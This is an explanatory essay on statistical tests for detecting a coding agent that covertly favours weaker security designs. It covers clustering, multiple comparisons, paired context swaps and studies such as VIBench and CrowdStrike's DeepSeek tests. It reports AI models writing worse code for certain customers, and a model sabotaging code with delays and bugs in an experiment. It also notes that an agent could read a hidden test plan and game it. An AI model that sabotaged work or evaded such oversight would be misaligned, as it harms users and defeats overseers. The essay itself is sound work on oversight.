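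The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are only a few decisions. Gastwirth (2016), in *Statistical Testing of Peremptory Challenge Data for Possible Discrimination*, recommends Fisher's exact test for a similar problem, in which a prosecutor may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason. The test holds the group of potential jurors and the number of rejections fixed, and calculates the probability that random rejections would remove at least as many minority members as the prosecutor did.

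Suppose a prosecutor uses five of six rejections on minority members of a group of 30. If the group had six minority members, the probability of rejecting at least five of them at random is about 1 in 4,100. If it had 20, the probability is about one in three. The number of minority members rejected is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many were in the group. Gastwirth also warns that with such small numbers the test can easily miss a prosecutor whose odds of rejecting minority members are two or three times as high as for other members.

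A decision is more useful to the overseer when honest agents rarely choose the weaker option. If they choose it 10% of the time instead of 40%, a 15-point excess takes only about 70 decisions to detect, because the number of weaker choices an honest agent makes varies less. A high rate of weaker choices isn't evidence of sabotage if honest agents have the same rate. Kaur (2026) makes the equivalent argument in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about attempts to provoke harmful answers from a model. A technique that succeeds nine times in ten against both safe and unsafe models can't tell them apart.

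Kaur also calculates how weak the evidence from a clean result can be. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio between a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000 is 0.77, so the result barely favours the safer model. Passing the binomial test can be similarly weak evidence. With 141 decisions, an agent with a 15-point bias is only about a tenth as likely to pass as an honest one, so a pass is decent evidence against a bias that large. But an agent with a 5-point bias will pass about seven times in eight. An overseer who reports a pass should therefore also report the size of bias that the test could have caught.

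### A working model of the test

The closest test to this one that researchers have run is VIBench, a benchmark from *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). It measures whether models prefer their own provider's cloud services, for example whether Google's models write code that uses Google's services. The researchers call this vertical integration bias.

VIBench has 20 scenarios, such as storing files, managing passwords to other systems or passing messages between programs. In each one, several companies offer suitable, comparable services. The researchers tested ten models tied to a provider (Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba) and three comparison models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, with no known tie to those providers. They counted OpenAI's models as tied to both OpenAI's and Microsoft's services because the two companies are partners.

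Each scenario has four small programming tasks, and each task comes in three formats. The model writes code from a description, fills gaps in existing code, or writes code after reading a list of suitable services. With five attempts at each, the 13 models produced 15,600 programs. The estimate for one model then takes five steps:

1. A program searches the code for libraries, addresses and service names that identify a provider. If the code uses two providers, each gets half a point.
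2. In each scenario, the model's points for its own provider are averaged over its attempts. This is its selection rate.
3. The three comparison models' rates for that same provider are averaged, with equal weight, to give the baseline.
4. The baseline is subtracted from the model's rate, scenario by scenario.
5. The differences are averaged over the 20 scenarios, weighted by the number of attempts in each.

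Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 47.0% of the time, while the three comparison models averaged 28.2% (32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%). The difference of 18.8 percentage points was the largest in this part of the study. Five other models had significant positive effects: 12.2 points for Amazon's Nova Pro, 7.9 for GPT-5.4 Mini, and about 3 each for two IBM models and one of Alibaba's. Of the other four models, two had effects near zero and two had significant negative effects, including Amazon's Nova-2 Lite, which used Amazon's services 13.8 points less often than the comparison models did.

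Because the excess rate subtracts the baseline, an agent can strongly prefer one provider and still have no excess if other agents share that preference. In *The Invisible Hand*, an earlier study of seven models, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly each model spread its choices among providers, without comparing tied and untied models. All seven had strong preferences. For speech recognition, a DeepSeek model used Google's services in 98.6% of its answers, although DeepSeek isn't part of Google. When Catal and colleagues calculated both this unevenness and the excess rate for their own models, they found almost no correlation between the two.

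The choice of comparison models also affects the result. Catal and colleagues repeated the calculation with every subset of the three. Gemini 2.5 Flash's effect stayed positive, ranging from 13.3 to 28.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranged from −10.0 to +4.8, so even the direction of its preference is uncertain.

A more serious limit is that VIBench's significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between comparison models, of which there are only three. If a suspect and three honest models were drawn from the same pool, the suspect would have the highest rate of the four one time in four, however many decisions each made. Getting the false positive rate down to 1% by ranking alone would require 99 comparison agents. An overseer with three can say that the suspect differs from those three, but needs some other reason to believe that honest agents in general resemble them.

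#### Larger effects in agentic work

The researchers also had seven of the tied models and the three comparison models work as agents, each building ten-file projects. All seven tied models now favoured their own provider, by up to 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from −4.5 points when writing single programs to +16.3 as an agent. Testing it only with short prompts would have missed the preference it showed as an agent.

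Part of the increase might come from the larger task, since an agent that sees ten files listed may prefer one provider for all of them. To check, the researchers asked three models to write all ten files in a single answer, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 43.2% of the core files this way and in 79.0% as an agent. Nova Pro went from 23.3% to 70.0%, but GPT-5.4 Mini only from 37.9% to 43.5%. Working as an agent therefore had a large effect of its own in two of the three models, so a suspected agent should be tested on the kind of work it really does.

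Small details of the prompt, such as the order of the options, can matter just as much. When agents received a list of suitable services, a group of tied models chose their own provider 67.3% of the time if it came first and 30.2% if it came last. This 37-point gap is more than twice the bias in the running example. VIBench's main experiment shuffled the list and gave every model the same orderings. A test for weaker choices would need to do the same.

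VIBench measures a commercial preference. Amazon's message queue isn't less secure than Google's, and Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent or technical inferiority. An overseer could use the same estimator with "the weaker option" in place of "its own provider", but the scoring would be harder. Identifying a provider mostly means finding a name in the code, and two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on 93% of a sample of 400 programs. Their detector matched the agreed labels in 99.5% of cases, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they had already used the same sample to improve the detector. An overseer can expect less than 93% agreement between people who have to judge which of two acceptable designs is weaker.

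### Comparing like with like

VIBench subtracts the baseline separately in each scenario, which statisticians call stratifying. Suppose half of the honest agents' decisions were about password hashing, where they chose the weaker option 20% of the time, and half were about where to keep failure counts, where they chose it 60% of the time. Their pooled rate is 40%. Two suspect agents then make 200 decisions each. One is honest but mostly gets decisions about failure counts. The other mostly gets decisions about hashing, and on both kinds it chooses the weaker option 15 percentage points more often than honest agents do.

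| | Hashing: weaker choices | Counters: weaker choices | Overall rate | Pooled test | Stratified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 10 of 50 | 90 of 150 | 50% | 2.9 standard deviations above expected | exactly as expected |
| Biased agent | 63 of 180 | 15 of 20 | 39% | 0.3 below expected | 5.2 above expected |

The pooled test accuses the honest agent and clears the biased one. The stratified test works out what an honest agent would do with the same mix of decisions. If the suspect makes $n_k$ decisions of type $k$, takes the weaker option in $x_k$ of them, and the honest rate for that type is $p_k$, the number of standard deviations is

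$$\frac{\sum_k x_k-\sum_k n_kp_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k n_kp_k(1-p_k)}}.$$

For the biased agent, an honest agent's expected count is $180\times0.2+20\times0.6=48$. The actual count is 78 and the standard deviation is about 5.8.

The definition of a decision type should include everything that changes the honest rate, which may mean the programming language, the instructions and the security of the surrounding code. Narrow types will contain few decisions each, but the formula adds up the results from all types before the agent is judged, so even a type with four decisions contributes. Gastwirth handles a series of small trials similarly, by running Fisher's test on each and combining the results instead of pooling all the jurors.

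Testing every type separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If an overseer tests 20 types at a false positive rate of 1% each, and the results are independent, an honest agent has an 18% chance of failing at least one test. The simplest remedy is to divide the 1% by 20, but each test then needs more decisions. Catal and colleagues had the same problem with ten models and used a correction that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results they reported as significant.

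### Choices that come in clusters

The binomial test assumes that every decision is separate, but decisions within one project tend to go together. An agent that starts with a simple in-memory counter may keep everything else simple too. Ten decisions from one project are then worth less than ten decisions from ten projects. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluations:

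$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of decisions in each project and $\rho$ is the correlation between two decisions in the same project. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the adjustment as a sliding scale, from counting every decision in full when $\rho = 0$ to counting a whole project as one decision when $\rho = 1$.

With ten decisions per project and a correlation of 0.3 between decisions in the same project, the design effect is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, so the test for a 15-point excess needs about 522 decisions instead of 141. If the 200 decisions at the start of this section came from 20 such projects, they carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the excess falls from 4.3 standard deviations to about 2.25. That is below the threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false positive rate, so the result that looked like a 1-in-77,000 event would no longer trigger the alarm.

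Collecting more decisions from the same projects helps less and less. The test needs 63 projects with five decisions each, or 53 with ten each, so an overseer who can choose should sample a few decisions from many projects.

VIBench provides evidence that an agent's choices are linked. In its ten-file projects, four of the files did jobs unrelated to the first file's choice of provider. In a messaging project, for instance, one of them translated text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google also accounted for 90.3% of the provider choices in those four. This persistence figure isn't a correlation, because a model that always used Google would score 100% even if its first choice had no influence on the later ones. But the researchers also gave three models a first file that the researchers had written, using services from Google, Amazon, or Microsoft and OpenAI. The later,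 unrelated files used the same provider about 60% of the time, and about 50% of the time when that provider was a competitor of the model's developer.

Catal and colleagues dealt with this by bootstrapping whole projects. They drew projects at random from their results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the estimate. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the estimate varied. Keeping all the files from a project together avoided counting one choice repeated across several files as independent evidence.

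Such methods become unreliable when there are few clusters. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum is about 50, and with 11 to 20 clusters a test meant to flag 5% of honest cases can flag 8% to 12%. Twenty projects may therefore be too few even after the correction. Linked data caused a similar problem for Moultrie's lawyers. Each year six of the county's 18 grand jurors were holdovers from the year before, so the yearly totals counted some people twice, and Widener complained that nobody had separated out the holdovers.

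### Severity, and a test that shuffles the labels

So far every weaker choice has counted equally, but a 30-day session on an administrator's account is more useful to an attacker than a slightly weak password hash. A saboteur might behave normally in minor decisions and favour the weaker option only in serious ones.

Suppose 180 of the 200 decisions are minor and 20 are severe, and an honest agent takes the weaker option 40% of the time in both groups. The suspect takes it in 72 of the minor decisions, as expected, and in 15 of the severe ones, where 8 are expected. Its total of 87 is only about one standard deviation above the expected 80. If each severe choice counts ten times as much as a minor one, the suspect's score is $72+150=222$ against an expected 152. The standard deviation is then about 23, so the excess is about 3.1 standard deviations.

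Weighting makes the test less sensitive when the bias isn't concentrated in this way. A few decisions dominate the total, so chance matters more. For a bias spread evenly over all 200 decisions, the weighted test is only about as sensitive as an unweighted test on 66. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of saboteur to expect could run both the weighted and unweighted tests and split the permitted false positive rate between them.

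Weighted scores from clustered decisions don't follow a binomial distribution, and with few projects a normal distribution may not fit them well either. A permutation test doesn't need a formula for the distribution. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) used one to compare three ways of giving background information to coding agents. The researchers averaged the three attempts at each task so that each task, rather than each attempt, counted as one observation. They then shuffled the labels of the three methods within each task at least 10,000 times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. The real differences were no larger than those the shuffling typically produced.

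To test a suspected agent, an overseer would give it and a comparison agent the same projects and add up each agent's severity-weighted score in every project. The test statistic is the difference between the two agents' totals across all projects. The overseer then repeatedly shuffles the scores, tossing a coin for each project to decide whether to swap the two agents' scores. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Because all the decisions in a project are swapped together, the test accounts for clustering without requiring an estimate of the correlation between them.

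With ten projects there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible patterns of swaps. If the suspect has the worse score in all ten, only the real arrangement gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/1,024. With six projects the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 1.6%, so a test with a 1% limit could never flag the suspect.

The swaps are valid only if an honest suspect would be interchangeable with the comparison agent. If the two agents have different habits, the permutation test will produce a small p-value even if the suspect is honest, just as the binomial test would with the wrong baseline.

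### Why the plan comes first

These corrections leave the overseer many decisions, such as how to divide the decision types, which option is weaker in doubtful cases, how much a severe choice should count and which projects to include. Even if each is reasonable, an overseer who makes them after seeing the suspect's choices can unintentionally find a bias in almost any agent.

Suppose 40 of the 200 decisions are doubtful, with honest agents split evenly between the two options and experts unsure which is weaker. (When AI agents graded the options in published research, they rated about a third questionable, so a fifth is a reasonable assumption.) An honest suspect takes the weaker option in 64 of the 160 clear decisions, exactly as expected. The overseer then reviews the doubtful decisions and each time finds a good argument that the suspect picked the weaker option, which raises the count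 to 104. Applying the same labels to the comparison agents raises their expected count only to 84, because they picked the other option in half of the doubtful decisions. The honest suspect is now 2.9 standard deviations above the baseline, well past the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

Delegating the analysis to an AI agent doesn't remove the problem. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a result significant at the 5% level between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. Some corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't fix the error rate, because the data had also influenced which analyses they counted. A neutral prompt might produce fewer false findings, since this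 one encouraged the agents to search, but a request to find out whether an agent is committing sabotage isn't very neutral either.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for cases where the search has already happened. An AI analyst, unlike a human one, can start again with no memory of its first attempt, so they rerun it on many subsamples of the data. They measure how often it picks the same analysis again, both overall and when that analysis looks favourable, then multiply the p-value by the second frequency divided by the first. If the analyst is twice as likely to pick the analysis when it looks favourable as it is overall, a reported p-value of 3% becomes 6%. In simulations, this brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. The correction requires many reruns and an analyst that behaves consistently.

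A plan written in advance is simpler, but it has to specify the scorer as well as the statistics. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, showed how easily a language-model scorer can create a false effect. They asked models to pick out AI-written texts among scientific reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available, so presumably none were AI-written. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a combination as producing a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

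The proposed remedy is to publish the full procedure, then run it on the next suitable model released, so that nobody can tune the procedure to that model. In about 74% of the cases where a combination had produced a false effect on one model, it didn't produce one on the next, and the figure was 73% on a second task. About a quarter of the false effects therefore remained, perhaps because the models share some weaknesses. An overseer could similarly settle the test procedure first, then apply it to work that the suspected agent hasn't done yet.

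The plan should therefore include the scoring model's exact version, its full prompt and a rule for cases where scorers disagree. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also asks researchers to disclose their trial runs, including how many prompts they tried before settling on one. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers put their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in a locked file before collecting any data, so that the version history would show any later change. A plan for testing an agent would also specify the decision types, the ranking of options, the severity weights, the comparison agents, the alarm threshold and the number of decisions. The number of decisions has to be fixed in advance because an overseer who keeps checking and stops when the count looks bad will flag far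 more honest agents than intended, unless the test is designed for repeated checks.

A coding agent that can read the company's files might find the test plan, then choose well in the decisions being tested and badly in the rest. To prevent this, the overseer can store the plan where the agent can't access it and publish only a hash. The agent can't work out the plan from the hash, but anyone who later receives the plan can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

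Sometimes the overseer will notice a pattern that the plan didn't anticipate, such as a suspiciously high number of long sessions on administrators' accounts. The decisions that suggested the pattern can't also be used to test it, so the overseer should write down the new hypothesis and test it on fresh decisions. The overseer can usually get these by giving the coding agent more work.

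## Bias that appears only for certain users or projects

Suppose an agent builds login services for 20 customers and makes 50 design decisions for each. It takes the weaker option 40% of the time for 19 of them, just as honest agents do, but 80% of the time for the other, a human rights group. Across all 1,000 decisions, it makes 420 weaker choices, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the honest average of 400, so a test of the total would not flag it. Testing the human rights group's 50 decisions separately would reveal the bias, because 40 are weaker choices instead of the expected 20, an excess of 5.8 standard deviations.

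An attacker could plant a bias like this. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues made a code-completion model suggest insecure encryption settings only to certain developers or companies, according to *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024).

The overseer could test each customer separately, but every customer has its own code, rules and instructions, which also affect the design choices of honest agents. To get a baseline for the human rights group, the overseer would have to run comparison agents on the group's own projects, and those agents might share the bias.

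### Changing one detail

A paired experiment avoids this problem by comparing the agent with itself. The overseer gives the agent the same task twice, in separate sessions, and changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name. A general habit, such as always using PBKDF2, affects both versions and cancels out, but a bias against one customer doesn't, even if every other model on the market shares it. The overseer still needs to compare the agent with other agents, because a bias against all customers would also cancel out.

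Research on refusals shows the advantage of this design. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared Chinese and American models' refusals of political requests, but the result was inconclusive and depended on which models were in each group. The comparison within the Chinese models was much clearer, as they were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign country.

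The overseer should change only one detail at a time. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in 24 models, swapped the user's country and the target country at the same time, so the comparison couldn't show which one the models were reacting to. Separate estimates showed that the two effects were about equal in size in the control requests and cancelled out.

The detail must also be irrelevant to the task, because an honest developer might well take more care over a login service for a bank than one for a bakery. Even harmless changes of wording can affect the results. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one phrase at a time from coding prompts and concluded that phrasing affects how secure the code is. An overseer should therefore include some pairs where bias is implausible, such as a bakery and a bookshop, to see how much the results differ anyway.

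### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose the overseer runs 200 tasks in both contexts, with these results:

| | Weaker option in the neutral context | Stronger option in the neutral context |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker option in the suspect context** | 50 tasks | 30 tasks |
| **Stronger option in the suspect context** | 12 tasks | 108 tasks |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 158 tasks where the context made no difference. If the customer's name is irrelevant, each of the other 42 is equally likely to fall either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

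$$\chi^2=\frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12}=\frac{324}{42}\approx 7.7.$$

An agent that ignored the name would produce a value this large, in either direction, about once in 180 experiments. The estimated excess is (30 − 12)/200, or 9 percentage points.

If the overseer ignored the pairing and compared 80 weaker choices out of 200 with 62 out of 200, the difference would be 1.9 standard errors (the standard deviation of an estimate) instead of 2.8. On some tasks the agent tends to choose the weaker option in any context, and pairing removes that source of variation. The paired test still assumes that the 200 tasks are independent. If many come from one project, the overseer should instead use a permutation test that swaps whole projects.

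In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether describing the user changes the code a model writes. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming puzzles with no description, then again with each of 18 descriptions that combined a nationality, a gender and a level of experience. The largest difference was for a junior, non-binary Indian developer. The model solved 78 puzzles only without that description and 40 only with it. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 1,500 comparisons.

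However, Gupta and colleagues had made 18 comparisons, enough to make a false alarm likely at a 5% false positive rate for each. They applied three corrections:

- **Bonferroni**, the simple division, requires each p-value to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028.
- **Holm** applies that limit to the smallest p-value, 0.05/17 to the next, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects.
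- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, as VIBench's correction did, and is more lenient when many effects are real.

Eight of the 18 descriptions had a p-value below 0.05, but only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, whichever correction the researchers used. The model scored lower with all 18 descriptions than without one, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every comparison used the same single run without a description. If that run happened to score unusually high, every description would look harmful. An overseer can reduce this risk by repeating the run without a description several times.

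The experiment provides little evidence about security. A static analyser found only 40 security issues in about 20,000 of Gemini's programs, because competition puzzles rarely involve a security decision. A paired test for sabotage needs tasks where the agent can choose a weaker option.

Missing answers may explain most of the difference in a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. It scored 4.5 points higher on average with a description than without one, and all 18 differences remained statistically significant after correction. But it failed to finish 275 answers without a description and an average of about 203 with one, and the published scores appear to count unfinished answers as wrong. Among the puzzles it did answer, it solved about 49.6% without a description and 51.0% with one, a difference of about 1.4 points.

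### DeepSeek and the Tibetan control system

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly so that filters on DeepSeek's app couldn't influence the results.

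The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. They combined each task with 121 versions of a one-line instruction telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most versions also named a customer or a place. One might end "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They repeated each combination five times, which made 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts for each model.

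A language-model judge scored every response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 randomly chosen responses to check the judge, which was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction named no customer or place, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1's code was also significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole solution in its reasoning.

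CrowdStrike lacked the information to establish a cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its models to write insecure code. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject unexpectedly worsens its behaviour elsewhere. A model trained to follow the Communist Party's views may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so behaved badly when they appeared in a prompt.

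#### Could the gap be chance?

CrowdStrike gives no p-value for the Tibetan control system, and doesn't state how many responses each rate rests on. The calculation here is therefore not CrowdStrike's, and it assumes 250 responses per rate, from 50 tasks repeated five times. The gap of 8.2 points, divided by its standard error, is

$$\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.190\times0.810}{250}+\dfrac{0.272\times0.728}{250}}}\approx\frac{0.082}{0.0375}\approx 2.2.$$

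For a single comparison planned in advance, that would give a p-value of about 0.03. But 120 contexts could each be compared with the neutral one, and even if none had any effect, three or four would be expected to differ this much by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons requires a p-value below 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, which takes a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. Reliably detecting an 8.2-point gap under that correction would take about 1,200 responses per context.

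The five repeats of each task also aren't independent, so the 250 responses carry less information than the formula assumes. But both contexts used the same 50 tasks, so comparing them task by task might be more sensitive. CrowdStrike's article doesn't include the task-level results needed for that.

The study's full data may provide stronger evidence than its headline figure. The published lists of customers and places fit a design with 121 contexts (13 + 12 × 9), in which 13 named organisations appeared alone and 12 general settings, including no setting, each appeared with eight places or groups and with none. Tibet would then appear in 12 × 50 × 5 = 3,000 responses. If the 8.2-point gap held across all of them, compared with 3,000 that named no place, it would be more than seven standard errors before adjusting for repeats. An overseer with many contexts can plan a pooled test like this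 from the start, since a single test for Tibet needs far less correction for multiple comparisons than 120 tests of separate combinations.

#### What the comparison changed

The neutral instruction in the headline comparison mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the comparison also changed two details at once. Lawfare, a national security publication, pointed out that readers could only guess how the model had done on control systems elsewhere. Press reports from September 2025 give a partial answer. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* put the rate for standard requests at about 23%, in tests that included control systems. If that rate applies to a control system with no stated location, mentioning Tibet added only about 4 percentage points, or 1.1 standard errors.

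Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek* reported that the same tests found a 42.1% rate for projects said to belong to the Islamic State. A gap that large is much less likely to be due to chance. But many developers and governments would want a model to be unhelpful to the Islamic State, so this result isn't evidence of loyalty to Beijing. DeepSeek also refused 61% of those requests, so the code it did write may have come from an unusual mix of tasks.

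The judge may also be biased. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding the customer's identity from the judge, and code written for a Tibetan bank may well name the bank in a comment. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) shows how much irrelevant text can affect a model's verdict. Llama 4 labelled 91% of sound C and C++ samples vulnerable with neutral wording, but only 57% with one positively framed version. This is another reason to remove names from the code before scoring.

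#### Overt flaws

Many of the flaws that CrowdStrike describes were clear defects, not choices between defensible designs such as Argon2 and PBKDF2. When asked for payment code for a Tibetan financial institution, DeepSeek-R1 hard-coded secret values, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. A web application it wrote for Uyghurs had a signup form and an administrator's panel but never checked who was logged in, so anybody could open the panel. When the request was repeated, 35% of the resulting applications hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. Applications for a football fan club also had flaws, but less severe ones.

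A competent reviewer should reject all of this code without any statistical analysis. The study is evidence that a customer's identity might affect the quality of a model's code, but it doesn't measure whether a model's choices among defensible designs are biased.

### Attempts to repeat the result

One group of researchers repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 but did not reproduce the result (gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*). They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, and saw no noticeable difference. They still saw none when they gave the judge simpler yes-or-no questions, or when they ran 282 tasks from another benchmark that used static analysis.

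This is only modest evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 responses per context, a test with a 5% false positive rate would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 40% of the time. The judge also labelled about 85% of the code vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz notes that the group had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

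Tests on newer models have had mixed results. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared code written for a US federal agency with code written for no specified user. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, found no backdoors and says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure work.

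The design had some good features, including four harmless controls such as a restaurant and a hobby photographer's website. But because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 contexts, that would be seven or eight runs for each combination. Some comparisons may have had many more, but Booz Allen published its percentages without sample sizes or margins of error.

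Small samples have misled researchers before. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested whether 46 models tended to refuse questions sensitive to the Chinese government. A first screen with 8 prompts suggested widespread bias, even in models from outside China. With 32 sensitive prompts and 32 matching harmless ones, the apparent bias disappeared for most Western frontier models.

The most careful follow-up on code is Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*. Luria's company, Hirundo, had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build a web service that stores users' secrets, 190 times for each named customer. Hirundo then attacked the running applications. Applications built for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than those built for "a Chinese defense contractor". Both customers do the same kind of work, so this comparison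 isolates the effect of the country better than CrowdStrike's did, and a working attack is more reliable evidence than a model's opinion.

A 19% relative increase is stronger evidence when the starting rate is higher. With 190 applications per customer, a rise from 50% to 59.5% is 1.9 standard errors, while a rise from 70% to 83.3% is 3.1. All the applications came from one task, so the result may not extend to other software. Hirundo reports that the gap vanished after it removed the model's political alignment. It sells this service, so the finding needs confirmation from someone with nothing to gain.

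These tests make it plausible that some models write worse code for some customers, and the evidence is best for Qwen3-Coder. They don't establish how large the effect is, or that it extends to choices between equally defensible designs.

### Companies that Claude likes less

In the first part of a 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged code during a contrived conflict of goals. Its instructions told it to serve American interests, and an email then announced that its company was abandoning that goal. The model added deliberate delays, needless loops and off-by-one errors, which were easy to spot. The experiment also tested whether the model writes worse code for companies it might dislike.

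In the second, more realistic part, the researcher had Claude choose between two large companies 50,000 times, which produced a ranking of 100 companies with Coca-Cola and Costco near the top and oil and gas firms near the bottom. Claude then wrote the same eight functions for each company, with the company's name only in a copyright notice at the top of the file. Claude's preference for a company had almost no correlation with how often the code passed its tests (0.03), how fast it ran (−0.01) or how much memory it used (0.02).

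This result is some evidence against a general tendency to punish disliked companies, but the experiment didn't measure security, and a name in a copyright notice is a weak cue. A bias against just one company would also barely change a correlation across all 100. To find such a bias, someone would have to compare each company with the rest and correct for 100 comparisons, or suspect the right company in advance.

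### Contexts that nobody thought to vary

The main limit of a paired experiment is that it can find only the biases someone thought to look for. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political triggers were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model. A saboteur could instead target a particular supplier, an obscure software project, or a combination such as hospitals that use a certain database. Just 100 possible details make 4,950 pairs, and testing them all would require a very large number of runs.

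Rerunning real past tasks narrows this gap, because the contexts come from the agent's own work and nobody has to guess them:

1. The overseer restores each project to its state before the agent started the task, along with the original instructions.
2. A program makes a second copy in which realistic substitutes replace the names of customers, people, places and web domains. It uses the same substitute everywhere, and the project's tests confirm that the copy still works.
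3. The agent does the task several times in each copy, with the same tools and in separate sessions.
4. A scorer who can't tell which copy the code came from records whether the agent took the weaker option.
5. The overseer compares the two copies task by task, first for each customer and then for all customers together.

*A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a security benchmark, uses a similar method to measure how the surrounding code affects a model. It removes part of a real project, has the model rewrite it from a description, and attacks the result. For each task, it takes the share of results that are secure when the model sees more of the project and subtracts the share when the model sees only the file it is working on. It runs each version three times and cautions that the differences still include random variation, which is a reason to use many tasks rather than one when testing whether a model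 treats a customer differently.

In the human rights group's case, the overseer wouldn't need to suspect anyone in particular. The agent would take the weaker option about 80% of the time in the original copies. If it was reacting to the name, that rate would fall to about 40% in the altered copies. With 20 customers, the overseer would correct for 20 comparisons instead of thousands.

The method works only if it replaces whatever the agent reacts to. If the altered project still contains Uyghur text, or a product that only one company makes, the agent may recognise the customer in both copies and choose the weaker design each time. Replacing more details makes recognition harder, but it also makes the tasks less alike. Removing a hospital's privacy rules along with its name, for instance, could change what an honest agent would build. Testing on past tasks also can't detect a bias against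 a customer the agent hasn't worked for yet.

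## Monitoring over time, and the bias that tests can miss

The binomial test's false positive rate applies to a single check after a fixed number of decisions. It doesn't hold if an overseer updates the count of weaker choices after each commit and raises an alarm as soon as the count looks bad. A coding agent may commit code dozens of times a day, so an overseer would want to monitor it this way.

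### False alarms from repeated checks

An honest agent's count fluctuates around its expected value. A test with a 1% false positive rate flags the agent if its count is more than 2.33 standard deviations above that value when the overseer checks. If the overseer checks after every commit, the agent gets flagged if its count is ever that high, even if it would have fallen back by the next day. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that with no limit on the number of checks, the probability of a false alarm reaches 100%. The paper is about A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. Many people running these tests watched the results come in.

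*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured the effect over a more realistic period by simulating surveys in which people chose between two imaginary politicians at random. A test with a 5% false positive rate, checked after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a non-existent preference in about 35% of the simulations. An anytime-valid test, which stays within its stated false positive rate however often someone checks it, did so in fewer than 5%.

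### Testing by betting

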